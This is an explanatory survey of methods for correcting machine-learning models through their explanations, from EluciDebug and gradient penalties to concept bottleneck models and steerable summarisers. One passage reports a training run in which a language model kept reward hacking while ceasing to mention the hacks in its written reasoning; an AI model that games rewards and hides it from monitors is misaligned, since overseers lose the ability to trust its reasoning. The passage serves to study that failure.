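Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Forty used it, and 37 used a version that only let them file messages, without explanations or word controls. Everyone started with 1,185 unlabelled messages and five labelled ones in each folder, and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

The EluciDebug group added 34.5 words on average, removed 8.2, adjusted words 18.3 times and labelled 47 messages, while the comparison group labelled 182. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a program puts the wrong messages in a folder or misses the right ones. Each action by the EluciDebug group raised the score by 0.34%, about twice the 0.16% in the comparison group. The final scores were 0.85 for the EluciDebug group and 0.77 for the comparison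 group.

That advantage depended on the classifiers' small vocabularies. When the researchers rebuilt each person's classifier using all the words in the messages that person had labelled, the comparison group scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87, because it had supplied almost four times as many labels. Each of the EluciDebug group's actions was still worth more (0.97% against 0.65%). Plain labelling may therefore be the better use of half an hour when there are plenty of messages and each takes a second to file. Editing words makes more sense when examples are scarce, such as when Alice's group has just started a project and nobody has written to her about it yet. The word-editing controls also seem to have drawn people away from labelling. Three people in the EluciDebug group labelled nothing, while everyone in the comparison group labelled at least 56 messages.

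To test understanding, the researchers gave participants three messages about swimming and tennis as the only training data, then asked where a program would file twelve more and why. They graded only the reasons. The EluciDebug group scored 15.8 out of 24, 52% higher than the comparison group's 10.4. Most of the gap came from questions about words that occurred in the training messages but were unrelated to either sport, where the EluciDebug group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the comparison group 2.8. Folder size also affected where the program filed messages, but most people in each group got none of the questions about it right, although the EluciDebug group had seen a chart of the sizes while they worked.

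The 52% probably overstates how much people learned, because the EluciDebug group could see a list of the classifier's important words during the test and the comparison group could not. The figure partly measures how well people can read that list. The design also can't separate the effect of seeing explanations from the effect of being able to edit them. Smith-Renner and colleagues later varied the two independently. People who understood the program better tended to build better classifiers, but the correlation was modest, at 0.28.

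### Adding the correction to the loss

Naive Bayes has one number for each word in each folder, so there is always a bar to drag. A neural network with hidden units has no such number to edit. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, therefore put the user's correction into the loss function and left it to training to find weights that satisfy it:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂xₙᵢ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

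The first term is the usual loss for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives that class. The last term is also standard and discourages large weights θ. The middle term contains the correction. The mask A is a grid of zeros and ones in which the user puts a 1 wherever input i should not matter for example n. The term squares the gradient with respect to each marked input and adds it to the loss. Unmarked inputs and examples add nothing to this term. The constant λ₁ sets how much the reasons count relative to the answers, and Ross and colleagues recommend choosing it so that the first and middle terms are similar in size.

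Suppose every hockey email in the training data mentions "stanley" and comes from Bob, and no baseball email mentions "stanley" or comes from Bob. Each input is +1 for yes and −1 for no, and the model adds up the two inputs multiplied by their weights. Weights of 1.5 and 1.5 give every hockey email a total of 3, and a probability of 0.95 of being about hockey. Weights of 3 and 0, or 0 and 3, give the same answers, so the first term is the same for all three pairs. The last term is smaller for the even split, because 1.5² + 1.5² is 4.5 and 3² is 9. Without correction, training will therefore make the model rely on Bob for half of its decision.

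Now the user marks the sender as irrelevant. With two classes, the gradient in the middle term is w(1 − 2p), where w is Bob's weight and p is the probability of hockey. For a hockey email this is 1.5 × (1 − 1.905), or about −1.36, and its square is 1.84. Even with λ₁ set to 1, that is far more than the email's ordinary loss of 0.05. Weights of 3 for "stanley" and 0 for Bob remove the penalty without changing any training answer, so training moves towards them. When Bob writes about baseball, the old weights give a total of −1.5 + 1.5 = 0, or a 50% chance of hockey, while the new ones give −3, or a 5% chance.

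The penalty shrinks gradients for irrelevant inputs but does not enlarge them for relevant ones. Ross and colleagues chose this design because a relevant input can rightly have a small gradient when the model is sure of its answer, and the right size isn't known in advance. They also chose a penalty over deleting the inputs marked irrelevant because people's masks may be imprecise.

The researchers tested the method on tiny coloured images that could be classified by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners matched and the three middle pixels of the top row all differed. In the other class, neither was true. The network learned the corner rule every time, but switched to the other rule when the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant. They had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, although 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them. At intermediate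 settings, the network used a mixture of both rules, so a correction can work partially.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a procedure for users who can't say in advance what is irrelevant. It trains a network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients, trains another network that has to avoid those inputs, and repeats. An expert then picks the network with the most sensible reasons. On the coloured images, the first two networks found the two rules and the third did no better than guessing, which suggested that there were no more rules to find.

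They tested for a planted shortcut with handwritten digits that had a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network that scored 96% on ordinary digits scored only 55% on this test, although its training accuracy rose to 99.6%. Gradient maps and LIME both highlighted the patch, and adding the penalty then solved the problem.

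### Adding counterexamples to the data

The gradient penalty works only on models that have gradients, and someone has to supply the masks. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a conversational version called CAIPI that works with any classifier. The program picks an example it is unsure about and displays its prediction with a LIME explanation. What happens next depends on the case:

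- If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the user does nothing.
- If the prediction is wrong, the user gives the right label. The program takes it for granted that the explanation was wrong too and does not ask about it.
- If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts that should not have counted.

CAIPI turns each of the user's marks into counterexamples, adds them to the training data, retrains the model and picks another example. Suppose the model correctly classifies one of Bob's emails as hockey but highlights his name, and the user marks the name as irrelevant. CAIPI makes several copies of the email, each with a different sender, and labels them all hockey. Because the copies differ only in their sender but have the same label, retraining pushes the sender's weight towards zero. The copies also solve Alice's earlier problem of separating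 Bob from the topic.

Teso and Kersting compared this method with the gradient penalty on clothing images with the same kind of corner patch. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) later also reported the training accuracy.

| Correction | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 48% |
| 1 counterexample per image | 93% | 82% |
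| 3 counterexamples per image | 92% | 85% |
| 5 counterexamples per image | 92% | 85% |
| Gradient penalty | 89% | 85% |

Adding one altered copy of each image removed most of the damage, and with three copies, counterexamples worked as well as the gradient penalty. The choice between them is therefore mostly practical. Counterexamples require believable replacements, which are easy to make for a sender's name but harder for part of an X-ray, and three copies per image make the training set four times as large. The gradient penalty requires no replacements or extra images, but it does require access to the network's internals.

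The simulated users behind these figures marked every irrelevant pixel and never made a mistake, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a busy person would achieve. The effect of corrections also depended on the type of model. On the coloured images from Ross and colleagues, a classifier that spread its weight over many features changed little, because it could keep using both rules. A similar classifier that favoured a few features moved clearly towards whichever rule the simulated user chose.

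Real users would also have to notice that the reasons are wrong. Teso and Kersting had 17 students watch a program learn to classify 3 × 3 images. The students knew the correct rule and saw the same predictions in three sessions. Without explanations, 35% believed that the program had learned the rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations settled on the correct pixels, and fell to 12% when they did not settle on them. Schramowski and colleagues repeated the study with 106 people and again found that wrong explanations lowered trust, even when the predictions had become perfect. These participants had an easy task, however, because they knew which two pixels to look for. The users in the dog-photograph study by Adebayo and colleagues did not know what the shortcut was, and many missed it.

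### Diseased leaves

Schramowski and colleagues applied these methods to a problem that nobody had introduced deliberately. Their networks classified small discs of sugar beet leaf as healthy or infected with *Cercospora beticola*, a fungus that causes leaf spots. One network used ordinary colour photographs, and the other used hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths, including some outside the visible range. Only about half of the infected discs had visible spots, yet the hyperspectral network scored 99%, which seemed too good for a difficult task.

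Grad-CAM maps showed that, for infected leaves, the network relied mainly on the agar, the nutrient jelly under the leaf discs, and made little use of the spots on the leaves. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently. This difference was a real sign of infection in that laboratory, but it can't help diagnose a leaf in a field, where there is no agar.

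After looking at the maps, a plant physiologist gave one general rule, that the background was never a valid reason, instead of correcting the images one by one. The researchers turned this rule into a mask for every image and retrained the networks with the loss from Ross and colleagues, applied to Grad-CAM's gradients rather than to those at the pixels. The hyperspectral network's maps then highlighted the leaf, often the spots themselves. Its accuracy on the original test images fell from 99% to 95%, as one would expect after removing a cue that worked on those images.

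Better maps alone would not prove that the network had stopped using the agar, so the researchers also changed the test images. They replaced everything around the leaf with a single value, the average of either the background or the whole image. The accuracies below weight healthy and infected leaves equally, so guessing would score 50%.

| Test images | Uncorrected network | Corrected network |
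|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Average background value | 81% | 87% |
| Average value of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The correction clearly changed the network's behaviour, since the uncorrected version did no better than chance with one of the replacement backgrounds. But the corrected network still lost 8 to 13 points when only the background changed. It may have kept some dependence on the agar, or the altered images may have been too unlike its training data. The correction worked less well for colour photographs. No setting the researchers tried completely removed that network's dependence on the background, and its accuracy of 87% does not show this. They suggest that the leaf itself carried too little information in visible light.

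In another test, a network had learned to recognise horses by a source tag in the corner of the photographs. After correction, the maps no longer highlighted the tag, but accuracy over five kinds of object fell from 78% to 73%, so a user who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the correction.

### Knowledge that doesn't fit in a mask

With a mask, a user can tell a model only that something should not matter. The doctors who examined the pneumonia model knew that asthma raises the risk. Marking it as irrelevant would have reduced its effect to zero, which is better than a protective effect but still wrong. The people who responded to mock-ups of email explanations also had more to say than a mask can express. A method called HINT, which Schramowski and colleagues also tried, lets experts mark where a model should look, but not what the evidence there means. To correct a named property,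 such as "has leaf spots", an expert needs a model that represents that property explicitly.

Experts in science and engineering often know the shape of a relationship. Researchers have built networks whose output can only rise as some input rises, or has to follow a convex curve. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, let the user supply a formula for the curve and fit the model's explanation to it. Partial dependence is the model's average prediction when one input is fixed and the others vary as they do in the data:

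PD(x) = (1/N) Σₙ f(x, zₙ)

Here x is the fixed input and zₙ contains the other inputs of example n. A plot of this average against x is a common visual explanation for models that work on tables of numbers.

One of their datasets gives the strength of 1,030 samples of concrete, and the paper that introduced it indicates that strength grows with the logarithm of age. The user therefore specifies the curve a × ln(age) + b without having to know a or b. Suppose the model's average prediction is 25 for concrete that is 7 days old, 38 at 14 days and 40 at 28 days. A logarithmic curve through the first and last points would pass through 32.5 at 14 days, so the model is 5.5 too high there, and the penalty for that point is 5.5², or about 30. The full loss is

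(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × average squared gap between the model's curve and the user's

Training alternates between fitting the network with the curve held still and refitting a and b to the network.

With only 25 or 50 training samples, the constraint reduced the prediction errors, but with 100, the unconstrained network was as accurate. The constraint helped more when Claes and colleagues trained only on concrete up to 15 days old and tested on older samples, but only if they enforced the curve at evenly spaced ages across the whole range. The errors were then close to those of a network trained on all ages. Enforcing the curve only at ages found in the training data helped a little at best, and with few samples it was worse than no constraint. The same happened with a dataset on the acidity of lakes and rivers. Expert knowledge seems most useful where training data are missing,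 provided that the training procedure applies it there.

The method still worked when the formulas encoding prior knowledge were deliberately made inaccurate, as long as they were reasonable approximations, and even a vague formula reduced errors outside the training range. But no experts took part in the experiments. The formulas came from publications or, for the artificial problems, from the equation that had generated the data. It remains untested whether a doctor or a civil engineer could write down a suitable curve and would notice if it was wrong.

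### When only the explanation changes

All of these methods except counterexamples adjust a model's explanations and rely on its behaviour changing as a result. Ross and colleagues explicitly assume that constraining the explanations should change the behaviour if the explanations describe it faithfully. However, a model can satisfy the constraint without changing its behaviour.

Suppose Bob's input is 0 or 1, and two hidden units together compute 2 × max(0, x − 0.25) − 2 × max(0, x − 0.75). The result is 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1, and the output layer multiplies it by 3. Changing the sender to Bob adds 3 to the total, which is enough to decide most emails. But the function rises only between 0.25 and 0.75, and no email has an input in that range. The gradient for Bob's input is therefore zero for every email, so the penalty is zero and a gradient map doesn't highlight his name. Integrated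 gradients, which follows the path from 0 to 1, would attribute the full 3 to Bob's input. Counterexamples would also expose the dependence, because they change the sender and require the same answer.

Partial dependence has a similar gap because it is an average. Predicted strengths of 20 and 30 for two concrete mixtures average 25, and so do predictions of 5 and 45. A model can therefore match the expert's curve while getting the effect of age backwards for some mixtures, if the errors cancel out. Claes and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can hide such differences and suggest constraining the curves for individual examples instead.

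In the tests on clothing, leaves and concrete, such evasions do not seem to have undone the corrections, since behaviour improved on changed or unfamiliar inputs. Language models give more reason for concern. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read this text as an explanation. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks (ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

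Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459.

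This was one small run and not part of training any released model. The increase in hacking may have had other causes, because training on a flawed score can encourage hacking by itself. There is better evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking in its reasoning, since mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty.

This outcome is more likely with written reasoning than with a heat map. A heat map is computed by a fixed formula after the network has answered, so training can change the map only by changing how the network responds to its input, although the flat step above shows that this need not remove the shortcut. The model itself produces written reasoning, so training can lower a penalty on certain words by making those words less likely, while leaving the process that leads to the shortcut in place.

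The text does affect the answer, though, because the model goes on to use it. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted faults into the written steps of 13 models as they solved mathematical problems. Arithmetic errors made small models lose 50 to 60% of their accuracy and large models much less, while superfluous steps reduced accuracy by at most 6%. So the reasoning is part of the computation, at least for the smaller models, but it can leave out other influences on the answer. It is therefore useful for spotting shortcuts, but changing it is a poor way to correct them. Google gives the accidental run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. It could count the silent hacks only because it had also examined the solutions.

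## Models with intermediate steps that a user can change

A plant expert can use a mask to mark the background of a picture as irrelevant, but not to specify that a particular leaf has spots. A concept bottleneck model allows this kind of correction because it predicts a list of named concepts from the input and then predicts the answer from that list alone. Changing an entry, such as whether the leaf has spots, can therefore change the answer. Other designs expose different intermediate steps, such as the passages a summary may draw on or the sentences a language model came close to generating.

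### How a concept bottleneck works

Early models of this kind recognised faces and animals from named attributes, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, brought the idea back with a simple recipe. They resize one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one unit per concept, and add a loss that trains each unit to match its concept. The network then consists of two functions:

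c = g(x)

y = f(c)

Here x is the input, such as a photograph, c is the list of concepts and y is the answer. The training examples need labels for the concepts as well as the answer, but new photographs need neither. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two functions:

- Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts and f to predict the answer from the true concepts. In use, f has to work with g's predictions, which it never saw in training.
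- Sequential training teaches g first, then teaches f on g's predictions.
- Joint training teaches both at once by minimising the loss for the answer plus λ times the loss for the concepts. With a small λ, the model can distort the concepts if that improves the answer.

Suppose a model uses three concepts to distinguish the Savannah sparrow from Le Conte's sparrow. For one photograph, g gives a probability of 0.2 for a striped chest, 0.3 for a warm-coloured chest and 0.6 for a white throat. The function f multiplies these by weights of 4, −3 and 1, then adds the results to a bias of −1. The total is 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.38 for Savannah, so the model predicts Le Conte's.

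A user sees that the chest is clearly striped and changes the 0.2 to 1. The program runs f again, but not g. The total is now 4 − 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 2.7, the probability of Savannah is 0.94, and the answer changes. The user only had to recognise stripes to make this correction, without knowing anything about sparrows.

Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. It changes the model's value for a concept, not the bird itself, and the concept doesn't have to cause the answer. If swelling is a good sign of arthritis, correcting a wrong value for swelling can make the model's arthritis grade more accurate, even if swelling never causes arthritis. Users can also intervene to find out what the model would have answered without the stripes.

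### The first results on birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the method on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts, and on 36,369 knee X-rays. The X-ray model graded arthritis from 0 to 3 based on ten concepts that radiologists already use, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space.

| Model | Typical error in the knee grade (root mean square) | Wrong bird species |
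|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.44 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.42 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.42 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.44 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task and reduced it by a few points on the bird task. It also made the models rely less on the background of an image. When the researchers gave each species its own kind of background in training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test, the ordinary network got 63% of the birds wrong and the bottleneck models got 48 to 50% wrong. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so it appears against many backgrounds in the training data.

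The researchers simulated interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also improved substantially, but only after several corrections, partly because the program chose the concepts to correct at random. Independent models gained the most because their f had learned from true concepts. One joint X-ray model with a very small λ got slightly worse when the researchers corrected its concepts.

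These simulated users never made mistakes. The recorded bird attributes also described the species rather than the individual photograph, so Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic.

### Concepts that carry hidden information

If correctly changing a concept's value makes a model less accurate, the model must have been using its concept values to carry information beyond what the concepts name. Researchers call this leakage. It can happen because a concept normally counts as correct if its value is on the right side of 0.5, so the exact value can carry other information. Suppose two species both have plain chests and nothing on the concept list separates them. Joint training can lead g to give "striped chest" a value of 0.1 for one species and 0.4 for the other. Both values count as "no stripes", so the concept is accurate, but f can use the exact value to tell the species apart.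 If a user sees a plain chest and changes the 0.4 to 0, the edit is correct, but the model now names the wrong species.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that classifies people as male partly by storing the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". The paper also points out that leakage like this is hard to detect because it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.

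Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage in terms of mutual information. I(a, b) measures how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer to begin with. The leakage of concept i is

max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ, y)/H(y))

where ĉᵢ is the model's value for the concept and cᵢ is the true one. If the two plain-chested species are equally common, the true concept is always "no" and reveals nothing about the species, so the second term is 0. The model's values of 0.1 and 0.4 reveal the species completely, so the first term is 1, and so is the leakage. A second score makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts.

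Accuracy figures can miss the problem entirely. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated pictures of shapes, and both scored 100% on the concepts and on the answers. When the researchers replaced every concept with its true value, one model kept the highest accuracy possible, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of it. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the score is a useful warning but can't replace a test with real interventions.

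Increasing λ reduces leakage, though not to zero, and too large a λ makes the answers worse. Rounding every concept to yes or no, combined with independent training, brought the leakage scores close to zero, but rounding does not guarantee that nothing leaks. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no features could capture a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits. Ten such features can distinguish 1,024 cases, which is more than enough to encode information that the concepts are not meant to represent.

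A model can also have a low leakage score because it doesn't use its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs and found 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, about 0.1 for two designs with richer concepts, and 0.002 for a fourth. The fourth scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image, so a user would learn little from reading its concepts.

### When the list is incomplete

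Models often leak because their concepts don't capture all the information the task requires. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the model's concepts, so the model may learn to encode that information in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade could then change the recommended treatment for reasons unrelated to the grade.

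One remedy is to give the model more room. In *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero replaced each concept's single number with a list of numbers, or vector. For every photograph, the network computes one vector for "striped" and another for "not striped", and mixes them in proportion to the probability of stripes:

ĉ × v⁺ + (1 − ĉ) × v⁻

A user who sets the concept to 1 selects v⁺. Because the network computes v⁺ from the photograph, v⁺ can still contain other useful information after the edit. Training includes random interventions so that f learns to respond to them. These models were about as accurate as ordinary networks or more accurate, and interventions helped them more than they helped standard bottleneck models.

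Critics worry about the extra capacity of concept embeddings. Parisini and colleagues argue that these embeddings favour accuracy over interpretability, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that they may be even less interpretable than the original design. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. On this view, leakage is harmless if editing a concept leaves the leaked information intact. An additional loss encourages this by training the model to answer correctly when every listed concept has its true value.

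Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on the bird photographs using only 22 concepts. A strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 extra unnamed units and the additional loss identified 73.3% and responded better to corrections. On average, 4.3 of its five most important units for each species were also in the strict model's top five, about the same overlap as between two strict models trained from different random starts. Without the additional loss, the overlap fell to 2.

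So leakage doesn't have to spoil interventions. But a user still can't tell what the 500 unnamed units respond to, and one might respond to the background. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general and doesn't try to rule them out here. A partial explanation may be acceptable to birdwatchers using an app, but it is harder to accept for the doctor in the biopsy example, who is responsible for the treatment and needs to know that the list is complete.

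### Users who are unsure or wrong

People have time for only a few corrections, so it matters which concepts they are asked about. In the sparrow example, the white throat is the most uncertain concept, with a predicted probability of 0.6, but a definite yes or no would only change the total to −0.1 or −1.1, and the answer would be Le Conte's either way. A striped chest has a predicted probability of only 0.2, but confirming it would reverse the answer. A good question therefore concerns a concept that is both uncertain and influential. Several groups have developed ways to choose such questions. Pugnana and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn when to defer to an expert who is sometimes wrong.

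Researchers did not test interventions with many real people until the mid-2020s. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiments, with 705 participants. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". The other distinguished Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows by six visible features. Each person classified ten items, and the model classified eight of them correctly.

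| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that the user can edit | 83% | 83% |

Being able to edit the concepts made practically no difference on average. Seeing them did help when the model was wrong about an email. In those cases, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer.

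About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the answer. Those who chose to edit may have been more careful, but Bogani and colleagues point out that excluding non-editors made no difference in the email study. They think editing helps when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to see. A sparrow's stripes are easier to agree on than time pressure in an email. For sparrows, people changed 33% of the wrong concepts and only 5% of the right ones, so they edited selectively but left most of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

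Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each. The seven who edited concepts were right 78.6% of the time, not clearly better than the other five, who were right 78.0% of the time. Only 14 of the 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis. The edits usually made the concepts more accurate but not the diagnosis, which suggests that the model weighed the concepts differently from the doctors.

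In the same project, 104 people played blackjack with a model's advice. Those who edited the model's concepts agreed with it more often, but their play did not improve significantly, and Furby and colleagues conclude that some of the added trust was misplaced. Both studies had small groups, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the large gains in the simulations came from a simulated user who knew every concept and corrected as many as the researchers chose, and neither was true of the people in these experiments.

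### The cost of labels

Labelling 112 attributes in each of 11,788 photographs takes about 1.3 million judgments. The bird dataset's original labels were also noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the attributes that most members of its species had. As a result, a bird photographed from behind can have the label "striped breast". Bogani and colleagues had to check the labels of their test images by hand.

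The expense of extra labels may be worthwhile when new examples are harder to get than labels. On the knee X-rays, a bottleneck model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. In medicine, asking a doctor to note a few more things about an existing X-ray may cost less than finding another patient.

Alternatively, a language model can propose the concepts, and a model trained on pictures and text can score how well each one fits each image. This requires no manual labelling, but Espinosa Zarlenga notes that these "label-free" models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, and that they need concepts that people can put into words and existing models understand. This need is a serious limit in specialised fields.

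Label-free models can also leak badly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about any image, so a model that still predicts the answer well must be getting its information some other way. A well-known label-free design leaked strongly because its final layer could predict the class from the exact values of the concepts.

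Another recent design uses an ordinary caption as the bottleneck, so a user can edit it by typing. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that adding a single concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong, for instance from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers. But each added concept came from the correct class, so the simulated user already knew the answer. A person who noticed something about the petals but didn't know the class would probably help less.

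### Language models with a concept layer

Concept layers also work in generative models. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) applies one to molecules, so a user can overwrite a property and the model will generate a molecule to match. A language model needs a far longer list of concepts because people write about so many subjects.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs compiled such a list in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with these concepts. They then trained Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters and a concept layer just before the step that scores each possible word.

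The layer is additive, so a word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from each concept and from an unnamed part. Suppose "rink" gets 2 points from the concept "ice hockey", 0.5 from "buildings" and 0.3 from the unnamed part. Its score is 2.8, and turning off "ice hockey" reduces it to 0.8. The model includes the unnamed part because even 33,000 concepts can't cover everything, but this part raises the same doubts as the 500 unnamed units in the bird model.

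On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments over a thousandfold range of computing power, the concept layer reduced performance by about the same amount throughout. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the unnamed part. This is good evidence that language models can have a concept layer without becoming much worse, at least at this size.

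Steering such a model should change the topic without ruining the text, so researchers measure both relevance and fluency. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a typical test with 100 concepts, such as "religion" and "space". The model continues 30 openings from news stories at different steering strengths, and another language model gives each result two ratings from 0 to 2, one for relevance to the concept and one for fluency. Plotting the two ratings shows how much fluency the text loses as relevance increases.

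Some of the evidence is anecdotal. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes a model in which few units are active at a time, so that people can interpret individual units and name them afterwards. Turning up a unit labelled "work" made a story that began "Once upon a time" markedly more about work.

Changing the topic of a story is also easier than correcting a mistake. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling-8B and a conventional language model on medical tasks. In Steerling-8B, the test involved overwriting the model's concepts with chosen values. The paper concludes that such methods cannot correct the models' errors, even though the models represent the relevant information almost perfectly. Like the skin study, this suggests that a correct concept helps little if the rest of the model doesn't use it.

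### Adding concepts to a finished model

Most people who want to steer a model can't train one from scratch. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits an already trained model's activations into simpler components. It finds concepts without labels, but they may not be the ones a user wants. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) examined these components in models that handle both images and text. They found that most were hard to interpret, hard to steer with, or both, and that concepts users wanted were often missing.

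Their remedy combines the two methods. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where some of the team work, the program scores every component for interpretability and steerability and removes those that score poorly. It then adds a small concept bottleneck for the concepts on the user's list that the remaining components don't cover. The new units are trained to match their concepts, respond to steering, and restore the quality lost by removing the old components.

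The combination improved interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5% on tasks including image generation. Part of this gain probably comes from removing the weakest components, which raises the average even if the others don't improve. Users may benefit more from being able to ask for a concept by name instead of searching for it among thousands of components.

### Hooks in a program that writes summaries

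When a person and a model write something together, the most useful intermediate step may be a decision about what to write. Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference*, build such decisions into the model as "hooks". A hook is a variable with a clear meaning that the model normally sets for itself but that the user can set instead. If x is the source document and z is the hook, the probability of the next word is

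p(word | x, text so far) = Σ_z p(word | x, text so far, z) × p(z | x, text so far)

Suppose a summariser has one hook, which controls whether the model may copy from a paragraph about polar ice. The model sets the hook to yes with probability 0.8. The next word is "ice" with probability 0.5 if the hook is yes and 0.05 if it is no, so the overall probability of "ice" is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41. If the user sets the hook to no, the probability drops to 0.05.

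The calculation also works in reverse, which Gehrmann and colleagues call backward inference. If the summary contains "ice" at that point, the probability that the hook was set to yes is 0.4/0.41, or about 98%. A program can use this method to estimate which parts of the document a given sentence is based on.

Their summariser has a hook for every word of the document and can copy a word only if its hook is set to yes. The interface shows the document on the left and the summary on the right. Blue marks the passages the user allows, red marks those the summary already covers, and grey bands connect each summary sentence to its sources.

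The researchers demonstrate it with an imaginary user, Anna, who is summarising a news article about water on Mars:

1. Anna allows the whole article and asks for three sentences. The grey bands show her that two of them come from a single long sentence in the article.
2. She wants more detail on the same points, so she restricts the blue area to the passages in red and asks for another sentence. She dislikes the result, deletes it, blocks the passage that influenced it most, and gets a sentence about the polar ice caps instead.
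3. She types "the water is ..." and the model finishes the sentence. She changes "is" to the past tense, and the red marks update to show the sources of the edited sentence.
4. She notices that the summary doesn't mention the depth of the ancient ocean, so she selects that passage and asks for a sentence about it. She then removes a repeated phrase and has a summary of six sentences.

With an ordinary summariser of the time, Anna could only have accepted the text or rewritten it herself. The hooks let her control the sources, but not whether the summary is faithful to them. The sentence she keeps in the third step describes the water, presumably instead of Mars, as probably "wet for a longer period of time" than scientists had thought.

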